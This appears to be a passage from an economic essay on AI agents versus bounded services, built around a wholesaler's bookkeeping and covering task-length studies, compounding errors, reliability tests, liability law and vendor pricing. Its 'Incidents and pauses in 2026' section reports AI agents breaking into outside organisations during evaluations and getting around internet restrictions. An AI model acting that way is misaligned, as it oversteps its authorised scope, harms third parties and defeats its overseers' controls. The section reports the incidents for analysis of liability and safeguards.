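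That last result is fragile. It disappears in the newer data when the analysis uses only tasks for which METR had timed people. The test also assumes that runs don't share hidden causes of failure and that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length. Even if the result is right, a rising rate could mean that errors accumulate, or just that long tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest. To find out which, researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, though Zhao checked the proofs. Still, it seems safe to conclude that short 80% horizons are poor evidence that an agent can be trusted more once it is well into a job.

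Horizons are very uncertain at the success rates that accountants care about. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's model puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes, while a curve of METR's form drawn through Claude's 50% and 80% horizons puts it at about seven seconds. Nobody knows which is closer, because Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the results.

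### The latest horizons

Time horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to measure them. In January 2026 it revised its task set, raising the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours, with plausible values from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR couldn't find the task length at which it would start to fail. David Rein of METR warned readers to take the noise in these estimates seriously. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks.

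METR's new round, published in November 2026, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The post's title adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and come without a margin of error. If the week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Ord's ratio would imply an 80% horizon of about 13 hours, and Claude Opus 4.5's ratio one of less than four hours.

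Models did much worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be because developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

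METR's older tasks also differ from real work in that they are self-contained and come with clear instructions. The people METR timed had never seen the projects, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the job. So an agent that completes a two-hour task may be doing what an experienced employee does in much less time. The wholesaler's bookkeeper, who knows which supplier settles breakages by email, might need only a minute to explain a missing $50.

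Data from inside AI companies may give a better idea of ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites figures that OpenAI released on its own research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that its models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and four months at one company is a short record. But the gap is in the direction one would expect if messy work is harder than clean tests.

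An agent that keeps working isn't necessarily worth its cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the agent is better value. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human cost is very uncertain, but on these figures it would have made sense to replace even the best agent with a person after it had spent about a third of its budget.

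### When errors lead to more errors

Compounding error looks discouraging, but the same arithmetic can make small improvements very valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how many steps a model can complete at a given success rate:

H = ln(success rate) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 in a row, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. A buyer of a short bounded service would barely notice this improvement of 0.9 percentage points, but a buyer of a long-horizon agent would get about ten times as much work between failures.

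They then tested whether p stays constant. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, the open model Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on.

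Part of the decline came from the length of the conversation. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The larger that share, the worse the model did at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. Very large models stayed nearly perfect after 100 correct turns but still got worse when the earlier answers were wrong.

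This gives bounded services an advantage that the checking illustration leaves out. When a service starts afresh on each task, its mistakes on one task can't cause more on the next. An agent can get some of the same benefit if its developer clears old exchanges from its record, which also helped in the experiment. A bookkeeper who finds an error should correct the agent's notes as well as the ledger.

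Self-conditioning may be a smaller problem in newer systems. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned at length before answering showed none, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up to 2,176 numbers in one turn, Claude Sonnet 4 up to 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 120. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 would have made about one every 10,000 additions.

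A spreadsheet would have made no errors, and a sensible agent would use one. The experiment is useful because it isolates persistence, so it shows a minimum requirement for long work, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Real tasks also involve choosing between actions and offer chances to undo mistakes. Their formula treats any error as fatal, so an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can work for longer than the formula predicts.

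### The same task, five times

Before leaving an agent unsupervised, a buyer also wants to know whether it will behave consistently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on each task from two benchmarks. One benchmark has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other simulates airline customer service, and the study used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that had no known errors. The study also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were.

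Newer models were much more accurate, but over these two years the combined reliability score rose only a little. It improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Part of the reason may be how Rabanser and colleagues score consistency. If p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeed, the score for a task is (2p̂ − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. A model that used to fail a task every time and now completes it three times out of five has improved, but its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.04. Consistency still matters to buyers, because they can't plan around an agent that closes the books in September and fails to in October.

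The agents coped well when a tool returned an error but had more trouble with changes in wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". In customer service, their most common violation was getting the amount of a charge or refund wrong, which would be a concern for a wholesaler.

An unreliable agent would be much easier to use if it flagged the work most likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent matches 400 payments for a bookkeeper, makes eight mistakes, and flags 40 matches as doubtful. If all eight mistakes are among the 40, the bookkeeper can ignore the other 360. This requires discrimination, which in statistics means reporting lower confidence on the cases the agent gets wrong. Discrimination differs from calibration, which means, for example, being right 80% of the time when reporting 80% confidence. An agent that reported 98% confidence in every match would be perfectly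 calibrated in this example, but its confidence would not help the bookkeeper decide which matches to check.

Recent models had much better calibration. Their discrimination generally improved in customer service but not on the general tasks, where it got worse in some of the newest models. So for open-ended work, at least, a firm can't yet rely on an agent to identify which of its results need checking.

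Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the reliability a firm should demand depends on whether a person reviews the work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a good assistant to a programmer who reads each change before accepting it. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds on its own. They tested only one agent design for each benchmark, and other designs might do better. A buyer can run a basic version of their test by giving an agent last month's accounts five times and comparing the results.

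### Checking several steps at once

So far this section has considered how often to check the work when every action is alike. In practice, some steps in a job are much easier for AI than others. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, the economists Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) ask which steps a firm should hand over together. They call a run of consecutive AI steps with a single human check at the end a "chain".

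If AI succeeds at step i with probability qᵢ, and checking the last step takes a person time t, the expected human time for the chain is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

because the AI has to repeat the whole chain until every step is right. This is nearly the same as the earlier illustration, except that the AI's own work costs nothing, as it might under a flat subscription. With s = 0, the best interval at 99% reliability would be about 100 actions instead of 36.

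Their example has three steps. The figures are invented, and it is easiest to read them as minutes.

| Step | A person does it | AI does it, a person checks each attempt | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 26.3 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 11.7 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4.4 | 90% |

If the firm picks whichever option takes less time for each step, a person does steps 1 and 2, AI does step 3, and the total is 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, at 4 minutes per attempt, the expected total is 15.6 minutes, or about four attempts. AI fails at step 2 most of the time, and a person would be better at it, but giving step 2 to a person would break the chain of AI steps, and someone would then also have to spend about 25 minutes on step 1.

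This result depends on the last check being quick and revealing every earlier error. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a report takes the same effort whether AI only wrote it or also found the data and ran the analysis, which is often untrue. A reader can judge a report's prose in a few minutes, but she has to go back and look at the data to know whether it was the right data to use. In the example, the three-step chain loses its advantage over the step-by-step arrangement once each check takes more than about nine minutes instead of four. They point out that chains can still be worthwhile when longer ones take longer to check, as long as the extra time is less than the added step would take separately.

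The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves. In another example from the same paper, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the job takes about 24 minutes. A firm that counts how many of its tasks AI can do will therefore overestimate the savings if those tasks are scattered through the day.

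For the same reason, improvements in AI can have little effect for a while and then a large one. In a two-step version of the example, with one hard step and one easy one, the firm uses no AI until the AI's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.5, and then hands over the easy step. Further improvements save less and less until quality reaches about 0.92, when handing over both steps together becomes worthwhile and the savings jump. A vendor of a bounded service for the easy step could do well for years and then suddenly lose its customers to a vendor that sells both steps.

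The theory also suggests where to put the remaining boundaries. In Demirer and colleagues' model, when a firm divides the steps among several workers, the cost of each handover is low if the work has reached a result that someone can describe briefly, and high if it is partway through a task. In the wholesaler's accounts, it is therefore better to stop after finishing the list of matched payments than in the middle of a dispute with a supplier about a broken crate. The argument for checking payments in advance still applies, so the wholesaler might let an agent collect the records, match the payments and prepare the entries as one chain, and have the bookkeeper check the work before anything reaches the ledger or the bank.

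To see whether firms already work this way, Demirer and colleagues combined a database of the tasks in more than 850 American occupations with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. The tasks people gave to AI clustered more than they would by chance. A task was about four to six percentage points more likely to be done with AI if a neighbouring task was, even when the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. The database doesn't list tasks in order, so the researchers had a language model arrange them, but they also found clustering, though a smaller effect, in business processes whose order practitioners had recorded.

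The runs were short, however, averaging 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. The data also can't show whether anyone checked the work between tasks, so even these short runs may not have been unsupervised.

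## Liability, permissions and the size of possible losses

A service that proposes payments and an agent that makes them may pick the wrong bank account equally often, say once in 1,000 payments. Suppose the wholesaler pays 400 bills a month, averaging $1,000, and never recovers money sent to the wrong account. An agent that pays the bills will lose $400 a month on average. If a service only proposes the payments and the bookkeeper catches nine in ten of its errors, the average loss is $40, which the agent could match only by making a tenth as many mistakes.

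Expected loss is the probability of a mistake multiplied by its cost. A more intelligent model mainly reduces the probability, while the authority that the firm grants largely determines the cost. An agent with full access to a $300,000 account can lose all of it by paying one forged invoice, even if it rarely makes that mistake. Greater intelligence can even increase the possible loss, because owners tend to give a system more authority after a few months without a mistake.

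### Capping the loss

Checking every payment isn't worthwhile here. At $1 per check, 400 checks cost $400 and prevent only $360 in losses. A check pays for itself only if

error rate × share of errors caught × amount of the payment > cost of the check

With these figures, that means payments above about $1,100. Suppose 40 of the bills average $5,500 and the other 360 average $500.

| Payments the bookkeeper checks | Cost of checks | Average loss that remains | Total per month |
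|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| All 400 | $400 | $40 | $440 |
| The 40 largest | $40 | $202 | $242 |

She will probably also read 40 payments more carefully than 400. If the agent's error rate fell to one in 10,000, the threshold would rise to about $11,000, so a more reliable agent can have a higher limit.

These are averages, and the owner may worry more about the worst case. A limit on each payment does little to prevent a large loss, because an agent that can pay $1,100 at a time could still empty the $300,000 account in 273 payments. The owner also needs a limit on the total. If the agent can pay out at most $15,000 a day without approval, and the bookkeeper compares its payments with the bank statement every three days, it can lose at most $45,000 before the bookkeeper has a chance to notice. Checking daily would cut that to $15,000.

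Making actions reversible also helps limit losses. If the bank holds each payment for a day and the bookkeeper checks the list every morning, she can cancel the wrong ones. The agent can also post ledger entries as drafts that become final only at the end of the month. But delays can cost the wholesaler money. If the bookkeeper is on holiday, it could miss a supplier's 2% discount for prompt payment, which is worth $110 on a $5,500 bill.

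These controls make part of the agent's work a bounded service. For a large payment, the agent finds the invoice, checks the details, proposes the payment and stops. It still chooses its own steps in the rest of the job. The owner doesn't have to choose one form for the whole job, and she can move the boundary by changing one number, the payment size above which the agent must stop.

A spending limit is more reliable when the bank enforces it than when the agent does. An agent told to spend no more than $15,000 a day may misunderstand the instruction, but the bank can still refuse any payment that would exceed the limit. Payment companies have begun to sell this kind of control. Forkast's *The 9th Circuit's browser analogy leaves a liability vacuum* reports that Mastercard launched a system in June 2026 that ties each agent to a verified person or firm and to programmed spending limits, and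 that Visa's rival schemes have more than 100 partners.

Spending limits cap only the losses an agent can cause by making payments. They don't protect against an agent emailing the customer list to a stranger or promising a buyer a discount.

### Suppliers that cannot pay

The wholesaler could ask its vendor to pay for any damage, but a vendor can pay only what it has. An accounting vendor with $2 million in assets might keep the ledgers of 1,000 firms. If its software has a 0.1% chance each year of corrupting all of them, which would cost the firms $50,000 each, or $50 million in total, the expected harm is $50,000 a year. But the vendor would go bankrupt after paying $2 million, so it expects to pay only $2,000 a year.

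Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to its assets, so it takes too little care. A better backup system that cost the vendor $10,000 and halved the risk would prevent $25,000 of expected harm but save the vendor only $1,000 in expected liability.

In Shavell's model, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and L is the loss. The best level of care minimises

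x + p(x)L

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. A firm that is indifferent to risk and has assets y, smaller than L, then minimises

x + p(x)y

Under a negligence rule, the vendor pays only if it took less than the proper level of care. For example, if each $10,000 spent on care halved the vendor's risk, the best level of care would be about $17,900.

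| Vendor's assets | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $0 | $0 |
| $20 million | $4,700 | $17,900 |
| $50 million | $17,900 | $17,900 |

Under strict liability, the vendor spends nothing on care until it has about $14.4 million in assets. Negligence gives a stronger incentive because a careful vendor is not liable, and in this example full care becomes worthwhile at about $18.4 million. Shavell had treated care as effort, and MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, objected that the comparison between the two rules changes if care costs money. The objection makes little difference to these figures because the spending is small relative to the vendor's assets. Neither rule makes care worthwhile for the vendor with $2 million in assets, so neither protects its customers.

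Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the vendor has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for $50 million of cover would be $50,000 a year, and $48,000 of that would pay for losses the vendor would otherwise leave to its customers. Shavell found that a firm indifferent to risk would buy no cover, and that a cautious one would buy it only if its assets exceeded a certain level.

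Small vendors therefore have an unfair advantage in risky work. With 1,000 customers, this one can charge each $48 a year less than a rival large enough to expect to pay for all losses. It may also offer products that a larger firm would avoid because the possible losses exceed the profits. A buyer who compares only prices and error rates won't see that a small vendor can't pay for the largest losses, and the vendor's written promise to cover all losses makes this harder to notice.

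Large vendors can promise more credibly than small ones to cover customers' losses, which helps them sell agents with wide authority. But they can also put a risky product in a subsidiary that owns very little, and even a large vendor's assets are limited. Copies of the same agent share faults, so many customers could lose money at once. If 100,000 customers each lost $50,000, the vendor could face $5 billion in claims.

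Limiting permissions can reduce the small vendor's disadvantage as well as the buyer's losses. If the vendor's service only proposes matches for payments, a failure might cost each of its 1,000 customers $500 to redo the work, or $500,000 in all. The vendor can afford to cover that loss, so it has the right incentive to prevent the failure. If the same vendor sold an agent that could lose $45,000 per customer, it could compensate only 44 of them. Small specialised firms are therefore better suited to selling services whose failures cause small losses, and buyers should want an agent with access to the bank to come from a vendor with substantial assets or good insurance.

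Governments can require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that such rules can shut out firms with few assets even when their work is worth doing. A specialist with an excellent matching service might be one of them. He also finds that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less careful if it can't.

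Shavell's 1986 article gives the example of a power company's insurer, which can easily verify that the company has installed a safety device but may struggle to tell how well it trains its operators. Similarly, an insurer can check that an AI agent has a daily limit of $15,000 much more easily than it can judge how well the vendor tested the model. Insurers therefore have a good reason to base premiums on permissions.

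### Who has to defend the result

Even a vendor that can pay for the damage cannot always take over the customer's responsibility. If the tax office asks why the wholesaler recorded a $50 credit, the owner has to explain it, and saying that the agent decided to record it is a weak explanation.

The theory in *Redrawing the AI Map* distinguishes the interface boundary, where the user starts a task and software routes the work, from the accountability boundary, where the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility sit. An orchestrator that makes outside services easy to combine moves the interface boundary outwards, but the accountability boundary may stay where it was. The wholesaler can then buy nearly all of the work on its accounts and still be responsible for them.

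Whether accountability can also move depends on verification cost, which here includes the cost of showing that a result is defensible, and on how far a contract, a professional rule or normal practice can shift responsibility to someone else. If verification cost is high or responsibility is hard to transfer, the theory predicts that whoever has to answer for the result will keep control of it.

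The wholesaler can buy invoice reading as a component because the total is easy to check and the task is easy to hand over. Signing the tax return is harder to hand over, even if the arithmetic takes only a minute to check, because the owner's signature carries a legal duty. Many jobs contain both kinds of work, and the theory predicts that firms will split them. For example, a firm would buy data entry from outside but keep decisions about disputed credits and the final approval in-house.

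The paper uses the term "accountability assets" for the resources that make a result defensible, including records of evidence, review routines, permissions and the right to sign. A general-purpose model may write an audit conclusion as well as a specialist product does, but the conclusion is worthless without supporting documents. Specialist vendors therefore still have something to sell after general models match their technical abilities.

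Agents need fuller records than ordinary software because the same request can lead to different steps on different days. The result alone won't show which emails the agent read or why it accepted the credit. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Amazon Injunction* points out that such records may be scattered across the user's device, the user's account and systems that the AI provider controls. A wholesaler that can't get these records from its vendor will have trouble explaining the entries in its ledger.

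The paper also describes "rule debt". Suppose the owner tells the agent to accept any credit under $100 if the supplier mentions damage. She later gives a second agent a limit of $50 and forgets about both. The firm now has conflicting policies in two sets of instructions, with no record of who approved them or whether anyone tested them. Older accounting software would usually have required someone to enter the rule on a settings page, where other people could find it.

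The theory is persuasive about audits and tax returns, but it is presented with examples rather than tests on data. It also explains little about work that nobody needs to defend, such as a first draft of a product description. And a contract shifts only part of the responsibility to a vendor that couldn't pay for the full loss. For example, an owner who accepts a $50 million guarantee from a firm with $2 million still carries most of the risk.

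### When an outsider relies on an agent

The losses so far have fallen on the firm that uses the agent or on its vendor's other customers. An agent also deals with outsiders, who usually know nothing about its limits.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts after a grandmother died. The chatbot said customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

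The case is famous for the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Those words are the tribunal's summary of what Air Canada's position amounted to, although *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes them as the airline's argument. The tribunal rejected that position because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

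This chatbot only answered questions and couldn't issue refunds or change bookings. It was about as bounded as a service can be, yet the airline still had to pay. The loss was small because only one passenger's fare was at stake.

Schneier argues that the law should go further and treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, as it would an employee who signs contracts in the company's name. *Moffatt* reached a similar result without relying on that idea. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) gives the common-law definition of agency as a relationship between two persons, a principal who has the right of control and an agent who agrees to act. Software isn't a person, so courts would have to apply these rules by analogy.

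The rules would matter greatly for spending limits. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gives the agent, from apparent authority, which the principal's conduct leads outsiders to believe the agent has. The wholesaler might tell its agent to order no more than $5,000 of stock. If the agent orders $30,000 of crates from the firm's usual email address, the supplier could argue that it reasonably believed the order was genuine. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* makes the same distinction for customer service bots. A bot's instructions determine what it may do, but a customer who hasn't seen them may reasonably rely on its promises.

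The wholesaler could also approve the order by accident. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. If the owner finds out about the $30,000 order and sells the crates anyway, she will probably have to pay for them. A limit that blocks the order before it reaches the supplier would protect her better.

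Vendors may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court let discrimination claims go ahead against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide in that ruling whether Workday was liable.

An August 2026 decision reached the opposite result on a narrower question. Amazon had sued Perplexity under the main federal anti-hacking law over its web browser's assistant, which can shop on a user's behalf. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order that had kept the assistant off Amazon's site. The court considered the assistant a tool and held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers.

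The decision depended on how Perplexity built the product. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions, but only the user's own browser communicated with Amazon. A court might rule differently on a vendor whose servers log in to the wholesaler's bank directly. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service under contract law, and the judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under the anti-hacking laws, and other claims remain open, so Forkast's description of the result as a liability vacuum seems too strong.

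### California and the European Union

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by the bill AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue as a defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule took effect on January 1, 2026. It could apply to the laboratory that trained a model, the vendor that adapted it and the wholesaler that used it.

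The section does not make any of them automatically liable. A defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that another party was partly at fault. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), explains that foreseeability is hard to apply to systems that behave unpredictably. A vendor can no longer defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, so the bill may change less than its supporters hoped. An agent's permissions could affect whether a harm counts as foreseeable, since it is easy to foresee that an agent with unlimited access to a bank account might send too much money.

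The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

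Several of its rules suit agents. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. A maker that still controls its software remains responsible for defects introduced by an update. If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely.

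But the directive won't help the wholesaler. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It therefore doesn't cover a corrupted business ledger or, apparently, money sent to the wrong account, which isn't a listed type of damage. For most of the losses in this example, the contract with the vendor will matter much more.

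The directive does affect vendors that build consumer products out of several services. If a budgeting app contains a defective component from another company and the defect injures someone, both companies are liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. No contract can take away the victim's rights. The app's maker can normally try to recover the money from its supplier, but if the supplier is a small software company and the two had agreed to waive this right of recovery, the app's maker bears the loss alone.

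This rule partly solves the judgment-proof problem for victims by giving them a second, possibly richer, company to sue. It also gives that company a reason to inspect its suppliers, limit what their components can do, or build the components itself. If all the responsible companies are insolvent, member states may, but don't have to, compensate victims through special schemes.

The EU had planned a second law for claims outside product liability. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to strengthen the procedural position of people who sue over harm from AI. In February 2025, it signalled that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between member states. It formally withdrew the proposal that October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025).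 A business that wants to sue an AI vendor for carelessness must therefore rely on national law, which can differ between countries.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

Spending limits and contracts protect the people who agreed to them, but in 2026, agents from two leading laboratories harmed people outside any such agreement.

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and took steps to contain them. An independent investigation by METR found that about 700 agents had taken part. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach.

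Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that its staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest incident was in April, and in September Reuters reported a fourth. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

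OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. After another agent got around internet restrictions on September 20, the company announced a pause on all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. On September 28, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

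A more capable model would not have been safer here, because these models could already get into other organisations' systems. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that could have capped its losses, and a limit on the agents' spending would have made no difference. An outsider needs a limit on which systems an agent can reach, and only the company running the agent can set that limit.

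## Mark-ups, bundling and control of access

Even if six services fitted together perfectly and made no mistakes, they could cost the wholesaler more than one product that does the whole job. Each vendor adds its own mark-up, and a vendor without competitors can add a large one. In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out what happens when several monopolists sell goods that customers need together. His example was copper and zinc, which manufacturers combine to make brass.

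### Six mark-ups

Suppose 700 firms might pay someone to close their monthly books. Some value this more than others, so if the total price is P dollars a month, 700 − P of them will buy. The job has the same six steps as before, all of them essential, and a different vendor has a monopoly on each. Suppose also that the vendors have no production costs, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

A vendor that charges p while the other five charge R between them earns p(700 − R − p), which is highest when p is half of 700 − R. When all six vendors set their prices this way, each charges $100, the total is $600, and only 100 firms buy. A single vendor selling all six steps would charge $350 and have 350 customers. The six separate vendors also earn less, $60,000 between them compared with $122,500 for the single vendor.

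The result is easier to generalise if we express P as a fraction of the highest price anyone would pay, and sales as a fraction of the 700 firms. Demand is then 1 − P, and n monopolists charge n/(n + 1) in total and sell 1/(n + 1). Six monopolists charge 6/7 in total and sell 1/7, while one integrated seller charges 1/2 and sells 1/2.

The separate vendors charge too much because each ignores the harm it does to the others. Suppose all six agreed to charge about $58 each, a sixth of $350. A vendor that broke the agreement by adding $1 would lose one customer but collect an extra dollar from the other 349, gaining about $291 overall. The lost customer would cost the other five vendors about $292 in total.

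Competition within a step removes that step's mark-up. If two vendors offer equally good matching services, each can take the other's customers by charging slightly less, so the price falls to the cost of production, which is zero here.

| Steps with only one vendor | Total price | Firms that buy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $600 | 100 |
| 3 | $525 | 175 |
| 2 | $467 | 233 |
| 1 | $350 | 350 |
| 0 | $0 | 700 |

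Separate services are therefore cheap only if every step has competing vendors. If only five of the six steps are competitive, the total price falls only to what an integrated monopolist would charge, because the vendor of the sixth step raises its price from $100 to $350. A buyer comparing the two forms should look at the least competitive step, since its vendor can take the savings from the other five.

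Real bills will rarely be this high. A bookkeeper competes with the software at most steps, and if she can do each step for $40, nobody can charge more than $240 for all six. A reseller could also negotiate with the six vendors and offer the whole job for $350, which would leave everyone better off. If two integrated vendors sold rival agents that each close the books, competition would push the price down to cost even if nobody sold the steps separately.

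### Costs that vendors can share

Mark-ups are only one reason to combine steps. An integrated vendor has to win the customer, pass its security review and connect to the customer's bank only once, whereas six separate vendors would each have to do all three. It can also use what it learns in one step to improve another. For example, if the bookkeeper corrects a match because a supplier had agreed to a credit, the vendor can use the correction when it drafts the owner's report. And if the ledger is $50 out, a vendor that sold "September closed" can't blame the error on another vendor, as any of the six could.

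Specialists have a different advantage because they can spread the cost of one difficult step over many clients. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek argue that this matters most where knowledge goes out of date quickly. A tax specialist can learn a rule change once for hundreds of firms, while a firm that does its own taxes has to learn it just for itself. Buyers can also replace a specialist without replacing everything else, which gives the specialist a reason to keep its price low and its quality high.

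Sharing the cost of a system also affects how much of a task is worth automating. Suppose reading invoices takes up $10,000 of a firm's staff time each year. A system that can do 90% of this work costs $5,000 a year, and one that can do 99% costs $100,000. A firm acting alone would choose the cheaper system, save $4,000 and keep someone to read the remaining invoices. If 1,000 firms shared the better system, each would pay $100 and save $9,800.

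These figures are invented, but Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, found the same pattern in a model of computer vision. They examined 420 tasks in 263 occupations, such as inspecting or sorting things by eye, and used a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts to find out how accurate the work had to be. In their own experiments, the extra data and computing needed to make a system more accurate rose steeply as it approached perfect accuracy.

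If every firm had to develop its own system, automation would be worthwhile for only about 11% of the pay that goes to these tasks. Most of the savings would come from partial automation, with people doing the rest. The share of pay worth automating would rise substantially if one service or agent could serve every firm in the economy that does the same task. The shared system would also be more accurate and would usually do the large majority of the work.

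Li and colleagues expect the same logic to apply to language models. It probably does, but less strongly for the wholesaler, because a general-purpose model can already read invoices without special training. Its developer has spread most of the cost over millions of users before an accounting vendor spends anything. The case for a specialist is stronger where the general model makes too many mistakes and fixing them is expensive.

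Shared services also leave each firm to handle a few odd cases itself, such as a supplier that settles breakages by email, because a vendor with thousands of clients has little reason to learn one client's exceptions.

Spreading fixed costs over many customers makes a shared service cheap, but those costs can also leave it without competitors. If two vendors each spend $100,000 a year on equally good invoice readers and then compete hard on price, the price may fall too low for either to recover its costs. One will probably leave, and the other can then raise its price. Specialisation and competition may therefore be hard to combine in the same step, at least in a small market.

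### What a customer's own agent can replace

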